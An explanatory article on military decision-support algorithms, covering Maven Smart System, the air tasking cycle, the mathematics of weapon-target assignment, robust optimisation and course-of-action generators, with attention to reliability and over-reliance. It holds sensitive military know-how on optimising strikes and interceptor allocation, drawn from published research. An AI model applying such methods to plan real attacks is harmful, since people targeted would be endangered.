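# Decision-support algorithms for allocating military assets and forecasting adversary behaviour: reliability and over-reliance

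## What the tools do and where they sit in military command

A decision-support tool is software that recommends, ranks or forecasts while a person keeps the formal authority to decide. Such software dates from the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes the early versions as elaborate decision trees to which programmers gradually added expert knowledge. Newer tools learn patterns from large amounts of data, and some include large language models, which are trained on very large collections of writing to produce text.

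A military decision-support tool might count vehicles in a satellite image, propose which aircraft should strike a bridge, warn that an artillery battery is about to run out of shells, or estimate whether an enemy brigade will cross a river. Different kinds of program do these jobs. Wood and colleagues argue that people should stop discussing them all as "AI", because a criticism of one system often does not apply to another.

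### Commanders, staffs and two kinds of advice

Command and control means the people, procedures and systems through which a commander directs forces. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) compares the NATO and US definitions. Both rest on the authority of a commander, which software does not have.

A commander of a large force cannot read every report or work out every route, so a staff does most of the work that comes before a decision. In a US air operations centre, separate teams write the guidance, select the targets, build the attack plan and produce the orders. The staff discard most of the alternatives before a plan reaches the commander. Decision-support tools are used mainly in this staff work, so they can narrow the options well before anyone with the authority to decide sees them.

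Allocation tools propose how to divide a force's own missiles, aircraft, fuel, trucks and other assets, while forecasting tools estimate what an opponent will choose to do. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interaction, for which nobody has accurate models or directly observed data. Predictions of an aircraft's fuel consumption are of the first kind. CSET gives "What will the enemy do?" as an example of a question whose uncertainty no tool can fully remove. Combat data are scarce, and an opponent has every reason to plant false signs in them.

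Allocating assets often requires a forecast. An ammunition resupply plan for artillery, for example, starts with an estimate of how much each battery will fire, which depends partly on what the enemy does. If the estimate is wrong, the software can send shells to the wrong battery even when its calculations are correct.

### Three days from guidance to strike

An air headquarters uses the US joint air tasking cycle, which takes about 72 hours, to turn a commander's objectives into a day of air operations. *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET study (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), describes the cycle's stages and assesses where software could help.

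| Stage | Hours before the flying day | Main product | Role for software, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Air Operations Directive | Not examined |
| Target development and nomination | 60 to 36 | Joint Integrated Prioritized Target List | One shared database in place of spreadsheets and slides |
| Weaponeering (matching weapons to targets) | 48 to 18, together with allocation | Inputs to the Air Battle Plan | Collecting facts on weapons, aircraft and crews; people choose |
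| Allocation | 48 to 18, together with weaponeering | Master Air Attack Plan | Scheduling algorithms like those of parcel firms |
| Order production | 18 to 12 | Air Tasking Order and two companion documents | Automatic drafting |
| Execution | 0, lasting 24 hours | The flights themselves | Existing tools already support it |
| Assessment | During and after the flying day | Damage assessment | Maven and similar tools already support it |

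When a commander wants an enemy air-defence radar destroyed, targeting staff gather imagery and signals reports on it, argue for its priority among the hundreds of targets in one cycle, and enter it on the prioritised list, which closes 36 hours before the flying day. Staff have done most of this coordination in Excel and PowerPoint. Differences in classification and poor communications often force commands to edit separate copies, which then stop matching. A planner with an old copy may still see a site listed as a target after a colleague has moved it to the no-strike list, the register of places that forces may not attack.

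The planners then pick a weapon based on how much damage the commander wants. Closing a building for a while takes a different bomb from destroying its contents. Because nobody knows exactly which aircraft will be fit to fly on the day, squadrons promise a set number of sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) with a general-purpose load, and the planners assign targets to those sorties. If the radar needs an unusual missile, somebody has to work it out with the squadron.

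Allocation matches the strike aircraft with crews, tankers to refuel them in the air, and perhaps escorts and jamming aircraft. A late target disrupts the whole plan, because another aircraft must replace the one taken from its mission, and the tankers have to move as well. Once the plan is settled, the order adds call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling times for every flight.

Even when everything works, the radar survives for three or four days after the guidance arrives. One of the two CSET authors saw this delay frustrate General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A faster procedure handles unexpected targets, but only a few aircraft stand by for it. The 72-hour timeline dates back to the Vietnam War and still appears in a 2024 Air Force manual.

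The Theater Battle Management Core System, which Lockheed Martin developed in the late 1990s, turns the attack plan into formatted orders. The Air Force is developing a cloud-based replacement, the Kessel Run All Domain Operations Suite, and has installed it at selected air operations centres. Smaller tools help plan airlift, schedule crews and match intelligence requests to sensors. As far as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco could establish, the Kessel Run suite is the only one of these newer tools that runs on live data in working centres, and no tool manages the whole cycle.

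They expect that scheduling software could cut allocation from 12–18 hours to a few hours, most of them spent on review. They base this projection on parcel delivery and a 2005 dissertation on the cycle, because nobody has built the tool yet. They would leave weaponeering to experienced people because they doubt that software can do it reliably.

They see data about the force's own side as the larger obstacle. They imagine a tool that finds two available F-35s and two pilots for a strike with a particular cruise missile. The squadron may hold the only record of whether those pilots are currently qualified to fire the missile. Without that record, the software could produce a plan that looks complete but can't be carried out.

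### Six functions

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define an AI-enabled decision-support system by six functions, all of which it must perform:

- ingest data of many kinds, from radar tracks and weather reports to briefing slides and chat messages, into a store that stays up to date;
- generate information that suits a particular user's part in a decision;
- enable users to build their own displays, reports and workflows;
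- automate steps that follow a decision, such as formatting a fire order and sending it to a battery;
- share the store with other authorised users, within the limits of their clearance;
- interface with existing military systems, so that nobody has to retype anything.

Recommendations and forecasts both belong under "generate". The system might suggest to an officer directing artillery which unit is best able to engage a target, or flag unusual enemy behaviour for a theatre commander and assess the risk.

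Much of the practical benefit comes from simpler functions, some of which need no machine learning. In 2025, for example, soldiers of a US Army aviation battalion in Iraq worked out how to load flight routes from their planning software directly into Maven, according to *TF Cardinal Innovates with Maven*, an article from the US military's media service, DVIDS. Staff had previously copied the routes onto the shared map by hand, risking an error each time.

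### Maven Smart System

Maven Smart System is the main US command-and-control software with AI functions. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video because its drones were recording far more than analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over.

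*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, outlines how the screen works. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite or drone pictures. When a user selects one, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the forces that could strike it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same system. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) calls the ranking component the "AI Asset Tasking Recommender".

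Language models came later and let users ask questions in ordinary English, search documents and sketch courses of action (candidate plans that state which forces do what, where and when). Anthropic's Claude was the first model in this role. After a contract dispute in 2026, the Pentagon required its suppliers to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and when CSIS wrote, it was unclear which model would replace Claude.

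The XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters for rapid deployment, developed Maven as a targeting tool through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In the first exercise, in late 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in the open and the system passed its position to a Marine missile unit, which took 743 minutes. By 2024 this step took less than one minute, a general of the corps told Military Times (*This system could allow small Army teams to hit 1,000 targets*, 2024). The improvement is in transmission speed, and the information transmitted can still be wrong.

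The best-known figure comes from Probasco (2024). *Building the Tech Coalition* reports that the corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people in its own cell, whereas the 2003 cell had "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". This compares the labour used in an exercise, where units fire at practice targets, with the labour used in a war. The two numbers may also count different groups, since the first covers people in the cell and the second may include all the staff who supported it.

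Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and attended one development exercise in June 2023. She published no timings or error rates, saying it was inappropriate to publish details of a system in operational use. Her account makes it believable that Maven removed a lot of clerical work, but it contains no evidence on how often the targets were correct or the recommended weapons suitable.

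Later accounts of this result are less careful. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves write that 20 people in 2022 did work that had required 2,000, without mentioning that this was in an exercise, and CSIS dates the same result to the exercises of 2023 and 2024. CSIS also claims that Maven speeds up targeting without loss of rigour or judgment, but it gives measures only of speed, volume and headcount.

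The figure of 1,000 an hour has also changed meaning. Probasco reported that Army leaders hoped firing units would one day make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. By March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was crediting Maven with 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Unlike generating recommendations, deciding on them takes human attention. Twenty people sharing 1,000 decisions an hour equally would have 72 seconds for each.

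Adoption is easier to document. The same agency's director said in May 2025 that Maven had 20,000 active users. CSIS estimates that it had about 80,000 a year later, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary directed that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. US officials say it played a large part in the bombing of Iran that year.

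The Marine Corps has gone furthest in making Maven routine. Military Times' *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (2026) reports that from July 2026 all Marine units had to file their situation reports through Maven, as structured data instead of written narrative. Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) reports that the service opened the system to every command in October; about 5,500 Marines had used it in one month that summer. A Marine counts as a user whether filing a report or choosing a target, so this figure does not show how many decisions depend on the software.

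In 2026 the Pentagon also extended Maven beyond targeting. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, listed logistics, supply chains, readiness, budget data, force disposition (which units are where) and simulation among the new uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 small applications inside Maven in the first two weeks of the Iran war, some of them to anticipate demand for munitions, and about half remain in use. Both figures come from one interview with the command's data chief, and The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) found no independent confirmation.

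### Other tools, and the strategy behind them

Some American tools were developed outside Maven. Thunderforge, contracted in March 2025, combines language models and other software to help theatre staffs decide where to send ships, aircraft and troops, a task that can take hundreds of hours, according to The Maritime Executive's *Indo-Pacific Command Gets AI Tools for Wargaming and Operational Planning* (2025). Ask Chief is a smaller tool, an Army chatbot built on an OpenAI model. In *New Sustainment Readiness and Maintenance AI Expert*, Vohra, Roland and Lovato, who work for the command that runs it, present it as a source of recommended actions for units with equipment out of service, but they give no accuracy figures.

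Ukraine's forces use Delta, which combines intelligence from many sources. Israel has used Gospel and Lavender to propose targets in Gaza. NATO acquired its own version of Maven in March 2025, and China is experimenting with decision support at the tactical and strategic levels.

The Department of War (2026), as the US Defense Department now calls itself, set up seven "pace-setting projects" in an AI strategy of 9 January 2026. One, Agent Network, develops AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to strikes, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Under the strategy, all parts of the department must also catalogue their data and make it available to AI systems.

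### Terms for judging a tool and its users

Reliability is how often a tool's output is right or usable under stated conditions. It can change with those conditions. For example, soldiers at Scarlet Dragon told Probasco's team that an algorithm's performance fell when the weather changed.

Calibration is how closely a tool's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated tool gives a 70 per cent chance of an enemy attack on each of a hundred occasions, about seventy attacks follow. A tool can be right most of the time and still be poorly calibrated. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that image classifiers sometimes give a wrong answer with high confidence.

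Over-reliance means following a tool more than its reliability warrants, so heavy use of a very reliable tool may be justified. Organisations as well as individuals can over-rely on a tool. For example, a headquarters might dismiss most of its ammunition planners after one good exercise and then have nobody to notice a bad resupply plan. CSET considers the danger greatest in extreme situations, when commanders will accept more risk and the software seems easy to use.

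Much over-reliance comes from automation bias, an individual's tendency to accept a tool's wrong advice or miss what it did not flag. For example, an analyst might confirm the tool's "missile launcher" label on what is plainly a fuel truck, or overlook a real launcher because the tool drew no yellow box around it.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a tool's advice when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgment. For example, a planner who once saw the software send a tanker to the wrong place might from then on build refuelling schedules by hand, even though they are worse than the software's.

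## How algorithms assign weapons, aircraft and supplies

Weapon-target assignment is the mathematical problem of dividing limited weapons among targets to do the most expected damage. Small versions can be solved by hand. Research on the problem began with a 1958 paper by Alan Manne, according to the survey *The Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* (Kline, Ahner and Hill, 2019). Scheduling strike aircraft or ammunition trucks involves different rules, but the software for it runs into many of the same difficulties.

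### The formula and a small example

A planner gives the program a value for each target, the stock of each type of weapon, and a kill probability for each pairing of weapon and target. The kill probability is the estimated chance that one weapon of that type destroys that target. If it is 0.6, the target survives one missile with probability 0.4, and two missiles with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. Multiplying the survival probability by the target's value gives its expected surviving value. The program looks for the assignment with the smallest total over all targets. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, writes the problem in essentially this form:

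minimise Σᵢ aᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

subject to Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≤ Dⱼ for every weapon type j

Here aᵢ is the value of target i, pᵢⱼ is the probability that one weapon of type j destroys it, xᵢⱼ is the number of type j weapons sent to it (a whole number, possibly zero), and Dⱼ is the number of type j weapons in stock. Σ means "add up" and Π means "multiply together".

Suppose three identical missiles can be fired at two targets. Target A has a value of 10 and a kill probability of 0.6, and target B has a value of 6 and a kill probability of 0.5. If all three missiles are fired, they can be divided between the targets in four ways.

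| Missiles on A | Missiles on B | Expected value left at A | Expected value left at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.64 | 6.00 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.60 | 3.00 | 4.60 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.00 | 1.50 | 5.50 |
| 0 | 3 | 10.00 | 0.75 | 10.75 |

The best plan fires two missiles at target A and one at target B, which leaves an expected surviving target value of 4.6. If jamming cuts the kill probability against A to 0.3, the same plan is still best, but the expected surviving value rises to 7.9. If the kill probability against A falls to 0.1, the best plan changes to one missile at A and two at B, which leaves 10.5, compared with 11.1 under the original plan.

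The two-and-one split is best for any kill probability against A between about 0.18 and 0.82. A tool can therefore recommend the right plan even if its figure for that probability is badly wrong, while greatly overestimating the damage the plan will do. An experienced officer reviewing the plan would find nothing odd in it. The error would matter if headquarters later sent aircraft past A on the assumption that A was probably destroyed.

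The multiplication is also valid only if the missiles succeed or fail independently. Two missiles that carry the same wrong coordinates will both miss. If every failure against A had a shared cause, the second missile would add nothing, and the plan would leave 7.0 instead of 4.6.

### Why some problems are easy and others hard

With 20 different weapons and 20 targets, there are 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, ways to assign each weapon to a target. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would take more than three billion years to check them all.

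Some large problems are still easy to solve. If all the weapons are identical, a program can assign them one at a time, each to the target where it removes the most expected value. In the example, the first missile would remove 6 points at A or 3 at B, so it goes to A. A second missile on A would remove only 2.4 more, so the next one goes to B. The last would remove 2.4 at A or 1.5 at B, so it goes to A. This method always gives the best plan because the missiles are interchangeable and each extra missile on a target removes less than the one before. Feghhi and colleagues (2021) list identical weapons among the special cases for which exact algorithms exist.

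Hong (2026) proved in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* that if the threats are identical too, the best single salvo spreads the interceptors as evenly as possible. For instance, a battery might fire four interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.5, at two incoming missiles. Firing two at each missile lets 0.5 missiles through on average, compared with 0.63 if every interceptor picked its missile at random.

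The problem becomes hard when the weapons differ. Suppose two targets have equal value and each weapon works equally well against either. The product of the two targets' survival probabilities is the same however the planner divides the weapons, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. To minimise their sum, the planner has to split the weapons into two groups that make the survival probabilities as nearly equal as possible. An online note, *Weapon-target assignment problem*, uses a case with two equal targets to prove that the problem is hard. It shows how to rewrite any instance of a problem already known to be hard, choosing numbers from a list so that their product equals a given number, as a weapon assignment.

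Weapon-target assignment is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check whether a given plan leaves less than, say, 50 points of value. But nobody has found a method guaranteed to find such a plan quickly in every case, and most specialists doubt that such a method exists.

### Searching for the best plan, or a good one

Exact methods avoid checking every plan by ruling out many at once. In branch and bound, the program fixes part of a plan and calculates the lowest value that could be left, however the rest is filled in. If this is higher than the value left by the best complete plan so far, the program drops every plan containing that part. Once it has found the plan that leaves 4.6 in the example, it can drop every plan with no missile on A, because A alone would leave 10.

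Exact methods for assigning weapons to targets have improved greatly. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2007) wrote in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* that no earlier exact method could solve even 20 weapons against 20 targets. Their own algorithms solved problems of 80 against 80 exactly and came close to the optimum for 200 against 200 within seconds. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) present a method in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* that handles 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop. They also report solving problems exactly in seconds that used to take hours.

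NP-completeness limits what anyone can guarantee in the worst case, but many actual problems are much easier. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) still calls exact methods impractical for large real-world allocations with several objectives. This claim is more convincing for problems with many added constraints than for the basic problem, where Bertsimas and Paskov's results suggest that exact methods can be practical.

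Norkin uses a different exact technique. Standard solvers work best with linear formulas, but multiplying survival probabilities produces a curve. Norkin takes logarithms to turn the multiplication into addition, then approximates the remaining curve with short straight segments, once from below and once from above. The true optimum lies between the two answers, so the planner can see how large the error might be and use more segments to reduce it.

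Much of the time in exact search goes into proving that a plan is the best. *A Decomposition Approach to Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Control* reports that, in a related problem of assigning vehicles to targets, the search found the best assignment after 8 branches on average but needed about 740 to prove that nothing better existed. A headquarters short of time can stop the search early and use the best plan found so far, often with little loss.

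A heuristic is a quick method that may not find the best plan. The simplest is the greedy method, which assigns weapons one at a time, each where it does the most good. It can fail badly when weapons differ. For example, suppose a radar and a bunker are each worth 10 points. A long-range missile has a kill probability of 0.9 against the radar and 0.8 against the bunker, while a short-range missile has 0.8 against the radar and only 0.1 against the bunker. The greedy method sends the long-range missile to the radar, because 0.9 is the highest figure, which leaves the short-range missile for the bunker. On average, targets worth 10 points survive under this plan, compared with 4 points if the missiles are swapped.

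Typical losses are smaller. In the vehicle problem, the greedy plan on average cost 1.33 times as much as the best one, and two steps of further search cut this ratio to 1.05. *Real-Time Heuristic Algorithms for the Static Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* (Kline, 2017), a US Army captain's thesis, presents a method that came within 6 per cent of the optimum on small problems. On larger ones, it did about as well as a leading heuristic in ten-thousandths of the time.

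Evolutionary heuristics start with a population of complete plans. The program keeps the better ones, combines parts of them, makes some random changes, and repeats this until the plans stop improving or time runs out. *Weapon Target Assignment with Combinatorial Optimization Techniques* compares one such heuristic, a genetic algorithm, with three methods that gradually alter a single plan. All four came close to the optimum on large problems. Two of the single-plan methods, simulated annealing and variable neighbourhood search, found better plans than the genetic algorithm did.

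Reinforcement learning does most of the computing before the battle. A program trains on many simulated engagements, adjusting itself towards the choices that scored well, and can then produce a new assignment almost immediately. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike* (2023) reports nearly optimal results about 1,000 times faster than an exact solver. The program did less well when the researchers lowered the threat level or changed the distribution of target values. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was built on and those in which it is used.

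*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) reports that a trained program reduced average damage by 21.94 per cent compared with a hand-written rule, over 500 simulated drone attacks. The paper compares the program only with that rule and with random choice, so the results don't show how far it was from the optimum. Both studies also depend on the kill probabilities that someone supplied to their simulators.

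Air-defence software often scores each pairing of interceptor and threat with a weighted sum of distance, speed, threat level and the importance of what lies in the threat's path. In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) of the German Aerospace Center call these weights brittle, because values that suit one attack may not suit the next. They gave a language model the same data without weights and report more consistent assignments, with less switching between targets. They tested it in simulation, with a coordinator that had complete information on every interceptor, threat and defended site. Unlike an exact solver, a language model can't give a reliable limit on how far its answer is from the optimum.

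### Keeping weapons for later threats

The basic formula covers a single salvo. In the dynamic version of the problem, the defender fires in several rounds, sees some of the results, and can keep weapons back.

Norkin notes that firing one shot at a time and stopping at the first hit gives the same chance of a hit as firing all the available shots at once, but uses fewer shots on average. With two missiles, each with a kill probability of 0.6, the chance of destroying the target is 0.84 either way, but a defender who waits for the first result fires only 1.4 missiles on average. The defender needs time for a second shot and a reliable report on the first.

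How many weapons to keep back depends on a forecast. For example, a battery has two interceptors, each with a kill probability of 0.6. One missile worth 10 points is approaching, an identical one may follow, and there is time for only one salvo at each. If the battery fires both interceptors now, it leaves an expected 1.6 points from the first missile and all 10 from the second, if the second comes. If it keeps one, it leaves an expected 4 points from each missile that comes. Keeping one is better when the chance of a second missile is above 40 per cent. A battery that estimates this chance at 20 per cent when it is really 70 will wrongly fire both, and a better optimisation algorithm will not correct that error.

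Waiting also leaves an attacker with worse information for the second batch of strikes than for the first. Targets that survive the first strikes move and camouflage themselves, according to *The weapon target assignment problem under uncertainty* (2021), a George Mason University thesis.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, studied a defender who must fire a fixed number of interceptors in each round, with no option to save some for later, and then learns which threats remain. The best way to spread the shots depends on whether the commander wants to clear all the threats as soon as possible, have the best chance of clearing them all by a deadline, or waste as few shots as possible before the deadline. For a ship that a single missile can sink, only the chance of stopping every missile in time matters. A port commander who expects more attacks the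 next day may care more about saving interceptors.

Calculating the best policy over all rounds takes a lot of computation, so Chen and colleagues tested simple rules. Spreading the shots evenly over the remaining threats is optimal for all three goals if the threats are equally hard to destroy, or if the defender has only two shots per round. This rule does better at clearing threats quickly than at meeting a deadline. Rules that account for each threat's difficulty came close to the optimum in numerical tests, but they require kill probabilities. Chen and colleagues recommend spreading shots evenly when nobody knows how hard the threats are to destroy, because that rule doesn't require those probabilities.

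### Scheduling sorties and ammunition

A program that schedules strike aircraft has to follow many rules at once: an aircraft can fly only one mission at a time, a tanker can supply only so much fuel, and a jamming aircraft has to arrive before the strike it protects. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare this to parcel delivery, with weapons as the parcels, bases as the warehouses and targets as the addresses. They consider ammunition resupply and strike scheduling mathematically the same problem, though the two differ in scale and complexity.

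The comparison with parcel delivery works best for the search algorithm and less well for the data it needs. Parcel firms have up-to-date records of their vehicles and staff, and they don't have to plan for attacks on their vans. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco concede that UPS does not deliver off-road or in contested areas, and they point to Army research on routing under those conditions. The danger to a convoy on a particular road is much harder to estimate than the traffic on it.

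They divide the resupply of Army artillery and missile units into four steps.

1. Planners forecast how much each unit will fire, from the tempo of operations, the planned targets and the enemy situation.
2. Units report the ammunition they have, how fast they are using it and what they will need over the next 24 to 72 hours. The Army calls these logistics status reports LOGSTATs.
3. Planners check the reports, find out what is available along the supply chain, and write the order.
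4. Planners match the order to trucks, crews and routes, and agree the movements with the commanders whose areas the convoys will cross.

Maven already holds the planned targets that the forecast needs. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose adding the stock reports, the location and condition of transport units, and a live map of usable routes. The software could then keep a draft ammunition order up to date for a commander to review and send. They expect it to produce a delivery plan in minutes, but nobody has built this extension, so the quality of its plans is untested.

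Fast replanning could also cause trouble. If a program recalculates the whole schedule whenever the data changes, even a small update can reassign many aircraft or trucks, including some whose crews have already prepared for their missions. Autenrieb and Ostermann describe a similar problem in air defence, where interceptors can switch back and forth between threats. Programmers can add a penalty for every change to the existing plan, though this makes the schedule somewhat less efficient.

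### Where allocation goes wrong

Published comparisons of algorithms mostly measure how close a plan comes to the best possible plan for the numbers supplied. On small problems, Kline's heuristic came within 6 per cent of that best plan. Errors in the inputs can easily matter more than the choice of algorithm. In the three-missile example, a kill probability of 0.3 instead of 0.6 raises the surviving value by 72 per cent, even with a perfect algorithm.

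Kill probabilities come from tests, training, exercises, past operations and personal experience, according to the George Mason thesis, and none of these reproduces the next battle exactly. Target values are even harder to check because they are judgments about what matters. In the example, B's value could range from about 1.9 to 9.6 without changing the best plan, so moderate disagreement among the staff about that value would do no harm. Misidentifying a target does much more damage. If A is a decoy, its true value is zero, and the recommended plan wastes two missiles on it. That plan leaves half of B's value, whereas firing all three missiles at B would have left an eighth.

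Stock data go out of date quickly in combat. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the LOGSTAT reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, but they give no error rate. An invented example shows how late reports can misdirect supplies. Two batteries each expect to fire 300 rounds in the next day, and a convoy has 300 rounds to divide between them. The reports show 200 rounds at the northern battery and 100 at the southern one, so the program sends 100 north and 200 south. But since those reports, the northern battery has fired 150 rounds and the southern battery has received 150 from another unit. The northern battery runs out after half a day, while the southern one ends the day with 150 rounds left. With current figures, the program would have sent 250 rounds north and 50 south, and both batteries would have had enough.

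Constraints can be missing too. For example, only the squadron may have a record of which F-35 pilots are qualified to fire a missile. A rule that only qualified pilots may fire the missile is easy to program, but it does nothing if the qualifications are not in the database. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that, in their experience, planners have had similar last-minute questions, such as whether an aircraft was certified for a weapon, whether drop tanks were available to extend its range, and which Tomahawk missiles a ship could still fire after half its launch cells had failed.

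The basic formula for assigning weapons to targets also leaves out practical considerations. *Distributed Marginal Return* reviews versions that limit the number of weapons per target, penalise weapons that arrive at the wrong time, or let the kill probability fall over time. Without these additions, a plan could satisfy the formula even if the missile meant to blind a radar arrived after the aircraft it should protect.

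An algorithm can have the right data and rules but the wrong objective. Norkin warns that expected value alone may not be enough, because some targets must be destroyed with near certainty. If the commander in the example needs at least a 90 per cent chance of destroying A, all three missiles must be fired at A, and the total surviving value rises from 4.6 to 6.64. If the operation succeeds only when both targets are destroyed, the best plan is one missile on A and two on B, which destroys both with probability 0.45, compared with 0.42 for the plan with the lowest surviving value.

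The best plan can also depend on the cost of the weapons, so Norkin gives a version of the formula that adds the cost of every weapon fired. The third missile in the example removes 2.4 points of value, so it should not be fired if the commander values a missile at 2.5 points. Comparing missiles with targets on one scale is a judgment, and Norkin also describes a way to calculate the best plan for each possible budget, so that the commander can choose among them.

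The formula also leaves out civilians near a target, the risk to aircrews and the political effect of a strike, unless someone adds them as penalties or limits. A plan that the program reports as optimal can therefore be unacceptable, even though it is optimal in the mathematical sense.

### Robust optimisation and its cost

In robust optimisation, planners who doubt their inputs can give the program a range of possible values and ask for a plan that works across that range. Park and El-Amine (2023), in *The Robust Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, developed three models for uncertain information about targets. The first minimises the average loss over the possible conditions, the second minimises the loss in the worst case, and the third minimises the largest regret. Regret is the difference between a plan's loss and the loss under the best plan for the actual conditions.

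The models can give different answers even in a tiny problem. Suppose the planners don't know whether the enemy will jam the missiles sent to A. The kill probability there is 0.6 without jamming and 0.1 with it.

| Missiles on A and B | Value left without jamming | Value left with jamming | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 6.64 | 13.29 | 2.79 |
| 2 and 1 | 4.60 | 11.10 | 0.60 |
| 1 and 2 | 5.50 | 10.50 | 0.90 |
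| 0 and 3 | 10.75 | 10.75 | 6.15 |

A planner who wants the best worst case chooses one missile on A and two on B, because that plan leaves the least under jamming. Without jamming, it leaves 5.5 points instead of 4.6, about 20 per cent more. The original plan of two on A and one on B has the smallest regret. It also does better on average if the chance of jamming is below 60 per cent, while one on A and two on B does better above that.

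Putting an average kill probability into the ordinary formula gives an overly optimistic result whenever two or more weapons go to a target under the same uncertain conditions. If there is a 50% chance of jamming, the average kill probability is 0.35, and the formula gives 4.23 points left at A after two missiles. The correct expectation is 4.85, the average of 1.6 and 8.1.

Robust plans can also take much more computing. Park and El-Amine found that their average-case and worst-case models reduce to ordinary problems that are fairly easy to solve. Their regret model is less conservative, but its number of constraints grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Twenty targets with two possible kill probabilities each produce more than a million combinations, and each combination has its own best plan to compare against. Park and El-Amine wrote special algorithms to break the problem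 into parts, and these solved most of their test cases in reasonable time.

The width of the range is also a matter of judgment. A range that is too narrow omits the most damaging conditions, but widening it too far produces plans that use missiles on unlikely dangers. An opponent may also push conditions outside any range based on past data by responding to the allocation, for instance by jamming whichever missiles matter most.

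Robust optimisation can handle only the uncertainties that someone has entered. A planner who doubts a kill probability of 0.6 can replace it with a range of 0.1 to 0.6. But if pilot qualifications are missing from the database, the planner has no figure to widen, and someone still has to call the squadron to get them.

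## How software drafts and compares whole plans

Weapon-target assignment starts from a list of targets already chosen, but a battalion ordered to take a hill has no such list. Its staff must decide which company attacks, by which route, in what order and with what support, and they usually sketch several courses of action for the commander to compare. A course-of-action generator is software that drafts, scores and ranks these plans.

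### From the order to the ranked list

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a design for a generator that would follow the steps a military staff already uses. The paper explains those steps but reports no experiment, so it gives no evidence of how well software performs them.

1. A language model reads the written order from the higher headquarters. It extracts the stated tasks and proposes the unstated ones. An order to take an objective may imply, for example, that the unit must also secure the road to it.
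2. Other software reads the map. It overlays roads, rivers, high ground, obstacles and weather to show where troops can move and hide.
3. The program marks the enemy units that scouts and sensors have found. A model trained on the enemy's doctrine then estimates where the rest are, and the program picks the enemy's most likely plan.
4. A generator proposes several sets of movements for the friendly force.
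5. A simulator plays each of them against the enemy's most likely plan.
6. The program ranks the plans by chance of success, expected losses and reliability, and shows the commander its reasons.

In their example, a battalion has to secure Hill 500 and Route 1. Ridges across its path help the defenders, while the road runs in the direction of the attack. The enemy has two companies and a platoon in front and most of a company behind. A generator might propose one attack along the road and another around the side of the hill.

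The ranking of those two plans could depend on an artillery battery that nobody has seen. Park and colleagues propose drawing observed enemy units with solid lines and estimated ones with dashed lines, so that staff can tell them apart on the map. But the simulator needs a position for every unit, and it simulates fire from estimated units just as it does from observed ones. If the software has wrongly placed a battery behind the ridge, it may reject the better plan.

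Ranking plans against only the enemy's most likely plan can also put the wrong one first. Suppose the road attack succeeds 80 per cent of the time against that plan, but only 20 per cent of the time against the alternative. The flank attack succeeds 65 per cent of the time against both. The program ranks the road attack first, but that is the better choice only if the enemy's most likely plan has a probability above 75 per cent. Its probability could be 60 per cent, or even less when there are several alternatives.

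### Planners that search and planners that write

A planner built on search and simulation needs a simulator and a scoring method from the start. It tries many combinations of moves and keeps those that score well. Reinforcement learning does this during training, over thousands of simulated battles. A planner built on a language model reads a description of the situation and writes a plan directly, and a simulator may test it afterwards.

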